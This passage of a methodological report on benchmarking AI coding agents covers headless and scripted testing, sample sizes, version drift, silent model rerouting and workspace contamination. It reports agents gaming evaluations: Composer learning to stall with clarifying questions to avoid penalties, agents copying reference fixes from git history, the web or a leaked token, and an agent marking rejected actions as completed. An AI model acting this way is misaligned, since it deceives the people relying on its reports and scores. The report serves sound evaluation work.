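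Marceca and colleagues count 48 projects in total, which allows for one repeat per editor. But several of their averages for the repeat end in one third or two thirds, which suggests three repeats per editor and a total of 54.

### Scripts that operate the window

*ide-ai-benchmark* (ImBIOS, 2025) describes a small open-source framework for operating editors by script on Linux. It opens them on a virtual display, sends them simulated keystrokes and takes screenshots. Such a script depends closely on each editor's interface. In the project's settings, the shortcut for opening the AI chat is Ctrl+L in Cursor, Ctrl+I in Windsurf, and Ctrl+Shift+I in VS Code with Copilot. The project's description gives no results.

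A script that enters tasks through the interface can break when an update changes a shortcut or adds a welcome screen. Cursor's editor has had at least one major redesign and a change of name since October 2025, so a script used in a study lasting months would probably need repairs. The script also has to tell from the screen when the agent has finished. An agent that has stopped to ask for approval can look much like one that is waiting for a slow command.

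Keystrokes can land in the wrong panel without any warning. The agent then never receives the task, and the grader records a failure that the agent didn't cause. A tester can guard against this by saving a screenshot of each submitted prompt and counting undelivered tasks separately. A tester could also use a second AI agent that can operate a screen to enter the tasks. It would cope better with moved buttons but would add its own mistakes to those of the agent under test.

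Scripts of this kind test the product through the interface customers use. They make sense when the interface itself is under study or when the vendor offers no other way to automate the product. For measuring pass rates in Cursor, methods that bypass the editor window are much easier.

### Headless mode and SDKs

In headless mode, pop-ups and layout changes don't matter and a saved access key handles sign-in, but nobody is there to answer when the agent asks something.

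Cursor's *Using Headless CLI* explains that headless mode follows the same approval rules as an interactive session but can't prompt the user for approval. It allows edits inside the workspace and runs commands that the user has already allowed or that can run in a sandbox, a restricted environment. It rejects anything else that would need approval, including web fetches and changes outside the workspace. An agent that needs to install a missing package, for example, may fail at a step where a person would have clicked "allow." The --force option runs every action that the user or their team has not explicitly blocked. This has the same effect as a user approving every request, and is probably the better choice for measuring pass rates in a disposable workspace.

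The script must also recognize failed runs. When a headless run fails, Cursor's tool returns an error code and no well-formed structured output, according to Cursor's *Output format*. A script that doesn't check for the error could score the run as an empty answer. On a company account, an administrator may also have disabled headless mode, in which case the tool exits before it sends the prompt.

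An SDK gives the tester more control over the same process. In Cursor's Python SDK, an agent keeps earlier prompts in its conversation, so the tester needs a new agent for every run. A one-shot function creates an agent, sends one prompt, waits for the result and closes the agent. SDK runs draw on the same request pools as the editor, and a script that sends too many requests gets a rate-limit error, sometimes with a suggested waiting time. The script should wait and run the task again, since a customer's agent would not have failed the task for that reason.

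Default settings can differ depending on how the tester starts the agent. A local agent started through Cursor's SDK connects to the extra tools listed in a project's or user's settings files only if the script asks for those settings. Anthropic says headless Claude Code loads the same context as an interactive session by default, including hooks and plugins, unless the tester chooses a "bare" mode meant to give the same result on every machine. A tester who wants to reproduce a customer's setup should load the customer's settings in both products.

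Vendors say these routes run the same agent as their apps. Google offers its Antigravity agent in two desktop apps, a command-line tool and an SDK, and Astrum and Schlangen (2026) say in *Choosing your surface* that all four share one harness. The editor adds features that a headless run can't use. Developers can accept or reject changes line by line, and the agent can detect an error in the running program and offer a one-click fix. A headless pass rate may therefore be a good measure of the shared agent but miss some of what users gain from working with it in the editor.

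### The Agent Client Protocol

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) is an open standard for messages between a coding agent and an editor. It lets one company's agent work inside another company's editor. Developers can use Cursor's agent this way in JetBrains editors, Zed and Neovim. These developers normally connect to the agent through ACP, but users of Cursor's own desktop app don't need it.

A test script can take the editor's place. As Cursor's *ACP* describes, the script starts the agent as a subprocess, signs in, opens a session in a folder and sends the prompt. The agent streams back updates and sends a request when it needs approval for an action. The script can allow the action once, allow it from now on, or refuse it. If the script doesn't reply, the run can hang.

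Cursor's agent can also ask multiple-choice questions and request approval of a plan, and it waits for a response to either. The script can choose an option, skip the question or cancel. ACP is useful for testing agents that ask for clarification because the script can give the same answer every time and log the agent's questions.

Testers can also use a ready-made client such as motosan-dev's open-source *acp-cli*, which sends tasks to Claude, Codex, Gemini and other agents from the command line and has an option to approve all their requests. Using the same client for several products makes differences in the tester's own scripts less likely to affect a comparison.

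But Cursor's agent has not always behaved the same over ACP as elsewhere. A user's bug report on Cursor's forum, *ACP*, describes a July 2026 build in which the agent ignored the "auto-review" setting over ACP. That setting is supposed to let a classifier approve safe commands, but the agent asked permission for three harmless ones, including one that only printed the date. A second report, also headed *ACP*, describes rejected actions that the agent marked as completed without sending the script a permission request. A reply to a third, *MCP servers passed via session/new don't work in ACP mode*, acknowledged a "known gap" in approvals for extra tools supplied over the protocol. Cursor may have fixed any of these problems since, so a tester should try a few commands that need approval before starting the main runs.

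### The labor in 1,000 runs

The labor required for manual testing depends mostly on how much attention each run needs. The agent's working time matters less, because a person can do something else in the meantime or look after several windows at once. If each run takes 5 minutes of attention, 1,000 runs take about 83 hours, or two weeks of full-time work. At 20 minutes each, they take about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks.

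The times Marceca and colleagues logged fall mostly within this range. Checking the note manager took them 14 to 19 minutes per project with the older model and 4 to 6 minutes with the newer one, which left fewer errors to track down. With the older model, the average over all five applications was about 12 minutes per project. At that rate, 1,000 projects would take roughly 200 hours. Most of the time went into checking the applications, so automating entry alone would not have saved it.

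Automated projects can do far more runs. To find tasks that leading agents reliably fail, the benchmark project Terminal-Bench ran each of 6,627 candidate tasks 18 times, with three runs for each combination of three model families and two harnesses. At 5 minutes each, these roughly 119,000 runs would take nearly 10,000 hours.

### What 30 runs per agent can show

A tester who can't do 1,000 runs may settle for a few dozen per product. FrontierHarness, a comparison of command-line agents, is an example of a test this size. Runta, which sells computing environments for agents, ran nine harnesses in 12 configurations, all with the model Kimi K3. The 360 trials come to 30 per configuration, which is consistent with 30 tasks attempted once each.

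Much of the design is good. Every configuration used the same model and the same tasks, and each trial started from an identical copy of the machine. Runta also ran none of the tasks before the formal test. Dai (2026), who announced the results, explains that cached input is cheaper, so testers who try out a task the day before a cost comparison can make the measured run look less expensive than it should.

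FrontierHarness includes no editors, and its results page doesn't explain how Runta chose the tasks. The costs are harder to interpret than the pass rates because Dai gives $1.05 to $18.34 as the range of costs per pass, but the results page lists the same two figures as median costs per task.

Codex came first with 20 passes in 30 trials (66.7%), and Claude Code and one configuration of DeepSeek's harness tied for second with 19 each (63.3%). The 95% confidence interval for Codex's pass rate runs from about 49% to 81%. For OpenCode, which tied for last with 15 passes, it runs from about 33% to 67%.

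Even the gap between first and last is weak evidence. Since all the agents attempted the same tasks, two agents can be compared by counting the tasks that one passed and the other failed. Codex's five-task lead over OpenCode would be the strongest evidence if OpenCode passed no task that Codex failed. But if each of those five tasks were equally likely to favor either agent, all five would favor the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. This is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and any other pattern of passes with the same totals would be weaker evidence. FrontierHarness can help a tester find large differences worth checking, but its ranking does not reliably show which agent solves more tasks.

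### Getting more from a limited number of runs

Giving both agents the same tasks, known as pairing, is the cheapest improvement. If one agent truly solves 60% of tasks and the other 70%, a tester who gives them separate sets of tasks needs about 355 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the same tasks for both, the approximate number is

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²))² / d²

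where d is the true difference in pass rate and ψ is the share of tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. When Liu and Han changed the model, 26% of outcomes changed. Using that share for ψ, a tester needs about 200 paired tasks to detect a 10-point difference. The table gives the labor for two agents that attempt each task once.

| Difference to detect | Tasks | Runs | Labor at 5 minutes each | Labor at 20 minutes each |
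|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 30 | 60 | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| 10 points | 200 | 400 | 33 hours | 133 hours |
| 5 points | 800 | 1,600 | 133 hours | 533 hours |

The first row is optimistic because the formula is less accurate for small samples. A person can still reasonably test for a very large difference by hand, but testing for a 5-point difference needs a script.

Repeated runs also help, but how much depends on what the tester wants to measure. Suppose a third of the tasks always pass, a third always fail and the rest pass half the time, much as METR found with GPT-5 on tasks of around two hours. Suppose also that two equally good agents find the same tasks easy and hard. If each agent runs 30 tasks once, the difference between their scores has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 7.5 points. Three runs per task reduce it to 4.3. But for estimating one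 agent's pass rate on a wider population of similar tasks, three runs reduce the standard error only from 9.1 points to 8.1, while running 90 different tasks once each would reduce it to 5.3. Testers should therefore repeat tasks if they have few good ones, but if they have plenty, they should usually add more before running each task six times, as METR did.

Before the first scored run, the tester should also write down how to answer the agent. A simple rule might be to approve any command that stays inside the workspace, answer every question with the same sentence telling the agent to use its best judgment, and end the run after three such answers. Without a rule, a tester may help one product more than another. AIMultiple's stricter rule, to send the task once and give no guidance, is easier to apply but can penalize an agent for asking a sensible question. Approving everything also turns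 off a safety feature, so a study of how people supervise agents needs a different rule. Marceca and colleagues counted their corrective prompts but left out simple confirmations, because products differ in how often they ask. Publishing both counts would let readers see how much help each agent had. In its guidance, OpenAI asks outside evaluators who test an agent's strongest performance to report the setup and the effort allowed, both of which are affected by the tester's answers.

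The rules should also cover runs that fail for outside reasons. In Composio's *8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026*, a comparison published by a vendor of agent tools, the testers replaced runs spoiled by the model provider, the computing environment or the grader, using the same prompt and settings. They kept ordinary failures, including runs that ran out of time. Five tasks turned out not to allow a valid comparison, so the testers removed them for all eight harnesses, which were then still compared on the same tasks. Testers should settle these rules in advance, because someone who has already seen the scores may look harder for reasons to excuse a favored product's failures.

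A tester who reports headless results as results for the app should also run a small sample in the app's window. Running 20 tasks once headless and once in the window, with the same model, settings and answering rule, would take less than seven hours of manual work at 20 minutes per task. If outcomes change as often as the 13% that Liu and Han saw in plain reruns, two or three of the 20 tasks will differ by chance, and six or more will differ only about 4% of the time. A sample this small can't establish that the two routes are equivalent, so the tester should also read the runs that disagree. Even when the totals match, those runs can reveal a rejected command or a missing tool, which the tester can often fix before paying for the full test.

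## Establishing which version of the product was tested

A coding agent can change during a test even if the tester installs nothing, because the vendor controls the servers and often the model. Pinning means fixing the exact versions and settings of everything that affects a result. With an editor's agent, testers can pin most of what runs on their own computers but little of what runs on the vendor's machines. They have to record the rest as well as they can, and their score describes the product only as it was on the dates they tested it.

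### What can change between two runs

The table lists ten things that can differ between two runs of what looks like the same product.

| What can change | Can a tester see it? | Can a tester fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Editor or command-line build | Yes, from the version number | Usually, by keeping the installer and turning off updates |
| Instructions sent from the server | Rarely | No |
| Model snapshot | Sometimes, from an identifier in the logs | Only if the vendor offers dated snapshots |
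| Reasoning effort | Usually, in the settings | Yes, by setting it explicitly |
| Routing | Sometimes | Partly, by choosing a named model |
| Automatic fallback to another model | Often, from a notice or log entry | Sometimes |
| Context compression | Often that it happened, rarely how | Partly, by keeping tasks short |
| Code index | Its status, but not how it ranks results | Partly, by waiting until it is complete |
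| Extensions and extra tools | Yes | Yes |
| Account tier and experiments | The tier, but rarely the experiments | The tier only |

A build number does not fully identify the product tested, because vendors also use feature flags, switches that change how the software behaves without a new release. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that when OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025, its engineers removed more than 60 flags from the layers between the user and the model and began removing 80 more. Two people with the same Codex build could have been using somewhat different products.

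Model names have the same weakness. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current model, turns users' responses into a reward signal, adjusts the model, and checks the new version against its own benchmarks before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, and Cursor can release a new version behind its automatic model setting each time, so a two-week test could span as many as 67 versions of Composer. Cursor also compares versions by giving them to different users, so two testers working on the same afternoon may not get the same one.

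Such updates can change more than coding skill. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. Before this change, a tester who ended each run after three questions would have recorded a lower pass rate, even if Composer could still solve the same tasks.

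One name may also cover several variants. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) describes a standard version and a fast version with "the same intelligence" and says the fast one is the default. But the fast version costs three times as much per token, so a cost figure for "Composer 2" is hard to interpret unless the tester says which one they used.

Context compression is another source of change on long tasks. When a Codex conversation has nearly filled the context window, the harness prompts the model to summarize it, then starts again from the summary. OpenAI confirmed in tests that performance falls as the number of these compactions in a session rises. With Composer 2, Cursor made summarizing part of the model's training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a training run can contain several stretches of work linked by summaries, and the final reward applies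 to both the work and the summaries. A new version of Composer can therefore change what the agent remembers late in a task, even if the harness stays the same.

The account used for testing can also affect which models are available. On March 10, 2026, Codex users on free and paid plans reported that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had stopped working overnight, leaving only older models, according to *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum. The users at least got an error message, which a script can detect.

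Ordinary users often run into these parts of the product. *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2026) sorted 14,714 posts on Cursor's forum by topic. About 13% concerned context, indexing and related features, and another 11% concerned models and routing. These figures measure what people discuss, not how often the product changed.

### Routing and automatic fallback

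Routing and fallback can both cause a product to use a different model from the one named on the screen. In a fallback, the product sends the request to a second model after a safety check or a fault stops the one the user chose.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at cybersecurity and began rerouting some Codex requests from it to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers detect signs of suspicious activity and reroute high-risk traffic. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic, but it began rerouting requests before it added notices to tell users. According to the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user noticed on February 12, 2026, that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user then turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model in a completed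 response.

At the time, OpenAI made some of these checks at the account level, though it planned to move mostly to checks on each request. A few security tasks could therefore have affected a tester's later, unrelated runs. Using a separate account for security work reduces this risk.

Anthropic is more open about fallback with Claude Fable 5. When a safety check blocks a request in its apps, including Claude Code, the app reruns the request on Claude Opus 4.8 and shows a notice, Constellation Research reports. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an ordinary task can trigger one if the project contains security code. After the switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, according to Anthropic. One flagged file early in a long run could therefore leave Opus doing most of the work. Starting a new conversation for each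 run keeps the switch from carrying over to the next task.

A script can easily miss Claude Code's switch to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Code recorded the switch as a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Through the API, the check that triggered the switch produced a refusal unless the evaluator had set up a fallback. The UK's AI Security Institute says its evaluation tool, Inspect, lets testers name up to three fallback models and the order in which to try them. Results labelled "Fable 5" could therefore come from one model in an API test but two in Claude Code. Fallback models sometimes produce a nontrivial share of the output, such as the figure of about 4% that Artificial Analysis (2026) found in a September 2026 test of Fable 5.1.

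Some changes to a model's behavior don't show up in any identifier, including the model name in the logs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, and that the limits would not be visible to users. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which lists prompt modification and steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity) among the methods. If the model scores low on tasks such as building a training pipeline, a tester can't tell from the transcript whether it lacked the skill or Anthropic had restricted it.

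### The Composer 2 disclosure

Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, calling it "frontier-level at coding." It reported 61.3 on its own benchmark, CursorBench, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5, along with 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. In the announcement, Cursor credited the improvement to its "first continued pretraining run," which means further general training of an existing model, but didn't name that model.

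A developer who goes by Fynn identified it within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that sits between an app and the internet and displays what passes through, and found this model identifier:

accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast

Anysphere is Cursor's parent company, and Kimi K2.5 is Moonshot's open-weight model. "RL" usually stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. "0317" may mean March 17, two days before the launch, and "fast" matches the default variant. Fynn wrote, "At least rename the model ID," and reported that Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of inspection. Cursor soon blocked it again for Composer 2.

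Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, acknowledged the Kimi base within hours. He said it accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said that leaving the base out of the announcement had been a mistake. In a March 20 statement reproduced by Willison, Moonshot said it was proud to "provide the foundation" and that Cursor had access through an authorized partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, published on Cursor's site, also names Kimi K2.5 as the base.

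The omission also raised a licensing question, because Kimi K2.5's license requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model prominently in commercial products, according to *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (Tech Newsday, 2026). Moonshot initially raised concerns about this, then confirmed the partnership. In April, two US House committees asked Anysphere about its use of Chinese models, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November Cursor had told the committees it would explore phasing such models out. Later versions of Composer may therefore be built on a different model.

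Fynn, an outsider, was able to identify the base model only because Cursor had left a descriptive name in traffic that a proxy could read. The name alone did not prove which model Cursor had used until Cursor and Moonshot confirmed it. No outsider has verified Robinson's figure of a quarter.

VentureBeat reports that the identifier appeared in a request from Cursor's app, while Tech Newsday reports that it appeared in a response. A name in a response, as in the GPT-5.2 case, is better evidence of which model answered than a name in a request, which only shows which model the app requested. Even so, a name in a response is reliable only if the vendor labels its models honestly.

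Knowing the base model helps testers interpret results. A tester comparing Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, for example, should not treat them as unrelated, because they may share knowledge and weaknesses.

### Quality problems with no new model

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of periods when its products got worse even though it had not released a weaker model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers server faults in August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes to Claude Code and related products in March and April 2026.

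| Cause | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Servers set up for very long inputs received some ordinary requests | August 5 to September 16, 2025 | Worse responses |
| A misconfiguration corrupted the model's output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely next token | August 25 to September 12, 2025 | Inconsistent quality |
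| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| A new instruction limited the length of replies | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Worse coding |

Both times, users noticed the problems before Anthropic did. In 2025, complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't easily tell them from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks had not revealed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems in its tests or its employees' own use. It published its explanation about seven weeks after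 the first change, a delay that LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes.

An outside benchmark could easily have missed the same faults. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the product was meant to delete old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn. A script that opens a fresh session and sends one task would never have triggered this bug. A tester who set the effort level explicitly would not have seen the lower default, which most customers kept. Because the 2026 changes did not affect Anthropic's API, a tester running the same models in another harness would have found nothing wrong.

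The 2025 routing error would have been hard to detect for a different reason. One tester could have had a string of bad runs while another, using the same model on the same day, had none. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky," so once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too.

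One of Claude Code's instructions limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 words. It had passed weeks of internal testing before Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and tested each version on a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the length instruction reduced performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's Codex investigation found slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-answer, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions. It found no single large fault. OpenAI also reran its evaluations on every command-line release from version 0.40 onward. Version 0.45 performed equally well with about 10% fewer tokens, a change that pass rates alone would not have shown.

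Fitch, an outside developer, traced a Codex slowdown to a change that first shipped in version 0.43.0 on October 1, 2025, and reported the cause in January 2026. The slowdown appeared only in release builds and only with certain configurations of the user's environment. OpenAI's evaluations had included that version but missed the problem, perhaps because they weren't run on a machine configured that way.

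### Detecting drift with repeated tasks

To check whether a product has changed, a tester can run a fixed set of tasks at intervals and compare the pass rates. The difficulty is the number of runs. With separate samples in two periods, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of runs needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

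where p₁ and p₂ are the true pass rates before and after. For a fall from 60% to 50%, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 runs. The table shows other falls from 60%, with the time each period would take at 50 runs a day.

| New pass rate | Runs in each period | Days in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95 | 2 |
| 50% | 385 | 8 |
| 55% | 1,530 | 31 |
| 57% | 4,200 | 85 |

A tester who compares one day's 50 runs with another's has about a one-in-six chance of detecting the fall to 50%. Anthropic withdrew its length instruction, which had a 3% effect, after four days. If 3% means three percentage points, the effect corresponds roughly to the last row, and a daily check would almost certainly have missed it.

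Faults that affect only some users are even harder to detect. Suppose 16% of a tester's runs reach faulty servers, where the pass rate is 30% instead of 60%. The overall pass rate falls by less than 5 points, and detecting that drop takes nearly 1,700 runs in each period, or more if sticky routing makes the bad runs cluster.

Pairing also reduces the number of tasks needed here. In Liu and Han's plain reruns, 13% of outcomes changed. If 20% change between the periods, the earlier formula for paired tasks gives about 155 tasks, each run once per period, to detect a 10-point fall. The result applies most directly to those tasks, and the test will miss any fault that none of them triggers. A tester could therefore include a few unusual conditions, such as a conversation long enough to force compression or a session resumed after two hours.

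Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A tester who checks every day at the 5% level should expect an apparent change on about one day in 20 even if the product stays the same. It is better to treat the first alarm as a reason to run more tasks, and to announce a change only if the new runs confirm it. Logging tokens and time for each run takes almost no extra work and can reveal changes that pass rates don't.

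Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a daily test that always uses the latest Claude Code release and the strongest model. The results reflect what an up-to-date customer gets, but a confirmed drop could come from the release, the model or the servers. Running an older build alongside the current one would help separate these causes. If only the new build does worse, the cause is probably in that build. If both have declined since last month, the cause is more likely the model or the servers.

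### Keeping a version record

Since some changes come to light only weeks later, testers should record the version details of every run, even if nothing seems wrong. A useful record includes:

- start and end times, with the time zone;
- the build number, operating system, extensions, extra tools and any project instructions;
- the model the tester selected, and the model named in each response if the product shows it;
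- the reasoning effort, speed variant and routing setting, including any left at their defaults;
- every fallback, compression and error;
- the state of the code index at the start;
- the account tier and region.

Few published results give this much detail about the version tested. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard gives more than most, listing the model, harness, effort level and harness build for every entry. For example, GPT-5.4 mini ran in Codex 0.110.0 and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark in Codex 0.100.0, so the gap between their scores could partly reflect the difference in builds.

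Before the first scored run, the tester should turn off automatic updates for the editor and its extensions, and save a copy of the installer. Checking the build number at the start and end of each run reveals any updates that happen anyway. Archived builds can still work a year later, as Liu and Han showed by running an old Claude Code release. But an old build still uses the vendor's current servers, which may send it new instructions or eventually refuse the connection.

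When comparing products, a tester should interleave the runs, alternating between products task by task. If someone had tested Claude Code from April 16 to 20, 2026, and a rival the following week, Claude Code's score would have reflected the faulty length instruction, and nothing in the comparison would have shown this. Interleaving over two weeks would have spread Claude Code's runs across the faulty and repaired periods, so the tester might have noticed its results change partway through. Interleaving can't cancel a fault that affects only one vendor. It works better for comparing two ways of running the same product, such as the app and headless mode, because a server change is likely to affect both.

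The strongest remedy is for the vendor to supply a frozen build, keeping the harness, model snapshot and server settings constant until the test ends. Only the vendor can do this for a product like Cursor. The tester then needs some assurance that customers get the same build. A mismatch is a realistic concern, since Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to their quality problems by moving more of their own staff onto the versions that customers use. Running a small sample of tasks on the public product during the same week would reveal a large difference, though not a small one.

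### Repeating a run and reproducing a finding

Outsiders usually can't repeat a hosted product's run exactly, with the same steps and output from the same starting point. The model's output involves randomness, and the hardware can also cause differences between runs. The compiler bug of 2025 appeared only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and depended on which operations ran before or after it, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

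Reproducing a finding means reaching the same conclusion with new runs, and possibly with new tasks or a later version. Suppose a tester reports that an agent presents broken work as finished in 20% of failed runs. Another tester can check this by using the same definition of that behavior, comparable tasks and enough runs; the transcripts don't need to be identical. A finding that holds across several builds is more useful to a buyer, who will probably use a newer version than the one tested.

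Sometimes the original product is no longer available. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's planned withdrawal from Cursor, since postponed, would remove its models from Cursor's built-in selection, but developers could still use supported ones through their own API keys. A tester who switched to their own key would be checking an earlier finding under slightly different conditions.

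A later test may disagree with an earlier one because the product changed, the task sets differ, or one result is due to chance, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that the first tester made a mistake. Testers can rerun the original tasks on the current product to check whether the choice of tasks explains the disagreement, and on an archived build to help determine whether changes in the local software do. They may still be unable to rule out a change on the vendor's servers unless the vendor has kept the old configuration and agrees to run it again.

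## Controlling the workspace, the network and the test data

Two runs of the same agent version can differ if the agent starts with different files, finds traces of earlier work or can reach different parts of the internet. A clean run needs an identical starting folder, no memory of earlier runs, known network access, and credentials that give access only to what the task requires. A tester can arrange most of this for an editor on their own computer, but a hosted agent usually works on a machine that the vendor controls. In both cases the vendor receives the task, which is a problem if the tester wants to keep it secret.

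### What a clean run needs

Files from one run can help the agent in the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the project history left over from previous attempts. A full disk or a stale cache left by earlier runs can also make several runs fail for the same reason. The usual remedy is to start each run in a new container or virtual machine and delete it afterwards.

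The folder needs a neutral name as well as the right files, because the harness usually gives the model the folder's path. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of which cloud provider an agent picks when the instruction doesn't name one. The agent picked Microsoft's Azure, but every file path contained the computer's user name, "azureuser", so the testers couldn't tell whether the agent actually preferred Azure. In folders with names like "test" or "poc" (proof of concept), agents skipped authentication and simplified error handling. Given the same prompts, several models chose .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux.

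The machine's computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the setups with the most and the least resources. CAIS avoided this by giving every task 8 processors and 16 GB of memory.

An agent's credentials can give it access to the reference answers. During development, *SlackBench* (2026), a test of agents on collaborative software projects, gave agents a private GitHub access token that also worked for the repository containing the reference answers, and a few agents copied them. A token limited to the project under test would have prevented this.

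A developer's everyday computer is a poor place for a test because it holds other projects, saved passwords and old downloads. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested searched for the answer even in a sealed workspace, and warns that on a developer's machine the same searches would reach other repositories and credentials. But a bare container can make an editor's agent look worse than it is, because it may lack the language servers that editors often run to check code as it is written. Microsoft has seen agents use this feedback to correct mistakes before finishing a turn. The best compromise is probably a virtual machine with a full desktop and the tools customers normally have.

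Restoring that machine doesn't reset the vendor's servers. If a user lets Cursor index a project, Cursor may store file names and embeddings (numerical summaries of the code, which are used for search), according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Past conversations or account settings may also carry over.

With a hosted agent, the tester also depends on the vendor for a clean start. Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* states that each cloud agent runs in its own isolated virtual machine and that Cursor deletes the stored copy of the code when the agent finishes. This should keep one run's files out of the next, but an outsider can't inspect the machine to confirm it and can't easily tell whether two vendors' machines are equally powerful.

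### Cursor's audit of copied fixes

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that a project's maintainers fixed long ago, so the answers are on the public web and may also be in the task folder. Git, the program most developers use to track changes, keeps a project's history in a hidden subfolder. If someone builds a task by copying the current project and resetting the visible files to an earlier date, the later fix can remain in that history.

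In 2026, Cursor audited how often agents copied such fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI auditor that read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum reasoning setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the problem statement and the full transcript, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. It judged that the agent had done so in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it extracted the fix from the project's history.

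Cursor then reran the tests with the history removed and most internet access blocked.

| Benchmark | Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (maximum) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (maximum) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
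| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (maximum) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by about 3 points with open access but trailed it by more than 4 points under the restrictions. A buyer who relied on the open-access scores would have been partly comparing how often the two models looked up answers.

Opus could apparently solve most of the tasks counted in the 63% figure without the copied answer. Applied to a score of 87.1%, that figure implies that Opus passed about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar pattern. A frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after the testers blocked GitHub.

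Cursor sells Composer in competition with Anthropic's models, so it benefits from showing that a rival's score is inflated. The audit also favors tests built from private projects, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Cursor disclosed that Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study, which counts against a simple sales motive. Cursor gives no error rate for the auditor's judgments, so the drops in score, which don't depend on those judgments, are the stronger evidence.

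The size of the drops is less certain. Blocking the internet also stops honest uses, such as reading documentation, so part of the drop may not come from copying. Cursor's task environments also dated from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later fixes from the history. The wording of the instruction matters too, as Jain reports that attempts to cheat increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping, an instruction a tester might add to a headless run.

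### Sealing the history and the network

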